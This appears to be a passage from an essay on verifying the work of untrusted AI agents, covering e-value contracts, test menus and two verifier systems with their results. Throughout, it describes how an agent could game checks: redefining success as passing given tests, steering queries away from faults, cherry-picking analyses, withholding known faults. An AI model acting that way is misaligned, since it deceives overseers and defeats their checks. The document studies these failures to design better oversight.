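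Bates and colleagues propose a contract in which the company chooses, before the trial, how much profit it may earn after each possible result. The regulator accepts any schedule under which the average profit from an ineffective drug is no more than the cost of the trial. The profit divided by that cost is an e-value, because its average is at most 1 if the drug does not work. A company that wants an all-or-nothing licence worth 100 times the cost of the trial must therefore accept a test that ineffective drugs pass at most 1% of the time.

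A checker can also learn what the agent knows by letting it choose between contracts. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), the agent picks from a menu in which each contract sets a threshold, an up-front cost and a reward. Suppose approval is worth 10. A strict test costs 1 and passes 50% of good products and 1% of bad ones, while a lenient test costs 4 and passes 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones. The lenient test is the better deal only if the agent thinks its product is at least 68% likely to be good, so the checker can infer from the agent's choice how confident it is. An agent that knows its product is bad does best to take neither test.

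Rewarding a developer for evidence does not guarantee honest claims. Ramdas considers a developer who states the expected effect and the noise in the data before an experiment, and whose reward is the corresponding likelihood ratio. If the product has no effect and the noise is 2, a developer who claims an effect of 1 and a noise level of 1 can expect to get back about 4.5 times its costs. Ramdas constructs contracts that remove the incentive to exaggerate the effect, even if the developer doesn't know the noise level. For these contracts, Ramdas assumes that the experiment has a fixed cost that someone can verify, and does not cover a developer who also chooses when to stop.

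A charge discourages repeated attempts without dictating which tests to run. But the checker has to know what approval is worth to the agent. If an AI agent loses almost nothing by running a test and values release highly, no practical threshold is strict enough. Risk-averse agents with good products may also choose not to seek approval.

The payroll company could avoid the question by giving the agent one credit per program and requiring 20 for a release. The agent stakes its credit on tests that are fair bets if the program is faulty. Because this is an e-process without restarts, the agent's chance of getting a faulty program released is at most 5%, whatever its goal and however many attempts it makes. The agent must not move credits between programs, or it could earn them on sound programs and stake them on a faulty one.

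### Two verifiers that divide up the choices

The two verifiers from late 2026 that separate evidence from verdict use several of these rules when they check an agent's finished work.

| Choice | Sun and colleagues | Sanayei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests | One model lists the requirements and another proposes a check for each | An investigator chooses queries to settle a fixed list of criteria |
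| Form | A record of the agent's actions cannot settle a claim about the finished work | A separate component compares each claim with its source |
| Stopping | Every requirement needs a result, with a limited number of reruns | The investigator stops when it has settled every criterion or used up its budget |
| Disclosure | The system saves the checks and their results with the verdict | A log keeps accepted and rejected claims |

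In Sun and colleagues' system, the model that writes the final requirements receives the task and basic information about the starting files, but not the agent's work or the agent's account of that work. The agent therefore cannot redefine success as, say, passing the tests it was given. Another model looks for ways that wrong work could meet the requirements or correct work could fail them. The system never counts a crashed check as a pass.

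Sun and colleagues used the system to choose among five attempts at each of 89 programming tasks. At least one attempt was correct in 86 of the tasks. The system ranked a correct attempt first in 80, and a verifier that used the same model to give scores did so in 74. The comparison may overstate the new system's advantage, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any tied attempt was correct, and a system with five grades of verdict can produce more ties than one with fine-grained scores.

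Feedback from the verifier also helped an agent while it was working. The agent solved 73 of 87 programming tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37, but each task took roughly ten times as long.

Rules written in advance can also be too literal. One task allowed a program to use only three named software libraries, and the verifier rejected a correct solution because it also imported a standard part of the programming language. Replacing the verifier's model with a stronger one did not fix this error.

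Sanayei and colleagues limit how much each query returns and how long an investigation lasts, and they count any criterion still unresolved at the end as unmet. On 2,586 criteria that people had already judged, 94% of the failures their system reported were real, and it found 97% of the real failures. The strongest competing system scored 90% and 94% on these two measures and cost 30% more.

When Sanayei and colleagues removed parts of the system, their combined accuracy score fell most, from 0.96 to 0.81, without access to the record of the agent's actions. It fell only to 0.93 without the separate check on claims. Giving the investigator the whole record, instead of letting it query small portions, raised the score by 0.01 and tripled the cost.

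These results show that budgets and short queries need not reduce accuracy much when the investigator is trying to get the right answer. Neither team tested a hostile investigator, which could direct its queries away from a fault. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the same model played all six roles, so an unwanted aim in that model could affect both the checks it proposes and its review of them. Only written instructions kept each role to its permitted tools.

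### The gatherer's skill

The main objection to fixed rules is that they waste the gatherer's skill at finding faults. In Zhou and colleagues' audits, an auditor that adapted to each result found failures much more often than auditors that kept to a plan. Random draws would almost certainly not have produced the matrix that exposed the eigenvector program. One of its rows had entries around 10²³ and the other had entries below 1, while the benchmark's entries were mostly between −3 and 3.

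A fixed protocol can still let the agent search. The checker can count only its own random draws in favor of a program, let the agent run any other tests, and reject the program if any of those tests conclusively shows a fault. The agent's search can then only lower the chance of release, so it does not increase false acceptances. Sun and colleagues apply a similar rule, under which only conclusive evidence can refute a claim.

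For this to work, the checker must define in advance which inputs count. The extreme matrix was a fair test because the task allowed any matrix of ordinary computer numbers up to a certain size. If the payroll checker has not specified whether a week can contain 200 hours of overtime, an agent trying to get the program held can search for failures on payslips that no employee will ever receive.

The checker can still use inconclusive findings to decide where to look. If the agent suspects that the program often fails for people who change tax code mid-month, the checker can draw new cases from that group. The checker has to limit the number of suggestions or correct for it, because each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm.

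*"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2025) offers another way to use unplanned findings. It describes a study of sleep among poor city workers. The study's 31-page plan named daily net savings as a main outcome, but participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended, which made the measure misleading. The researchers argued that deposits were a better measure.

Sarfati and Vilfort correct unplanned findings for the condition under which the researcher would have reported them. Suppose an agent reports an unplanned difference only if its z-score is beyond 1.96 in either direction. If there is no real difference, 5% of results pass that cut-off and 3.6% are beyond 2.1, so 71% of the results it reports would be beyond 2.1. A reported z of 2.1 is therefore almost no evidence of a real difference. A z of 4 is still strong evidence, because only 0.13% of reported results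 would be that extreme by chance.

No correction is needed if the reason for departing from the plan was unrelated to the data. However, Sarfati and Vilfort assume that the researcher wants the truth. An untrusted agent could misstate its condition, or run 1,000 analyses and report only the most extreme, so the checker would have to set the condition itself and see every analysis.

None of this makes an unwilling agent search. An agent that wants the program released will not look for faults or report those it knows about. If it knows of a fault that affects one payslip in 100,000, the checker needs about 300,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding it. The company can run those tests, pay a second agent to look for the fault, or accept the risk that it is there.
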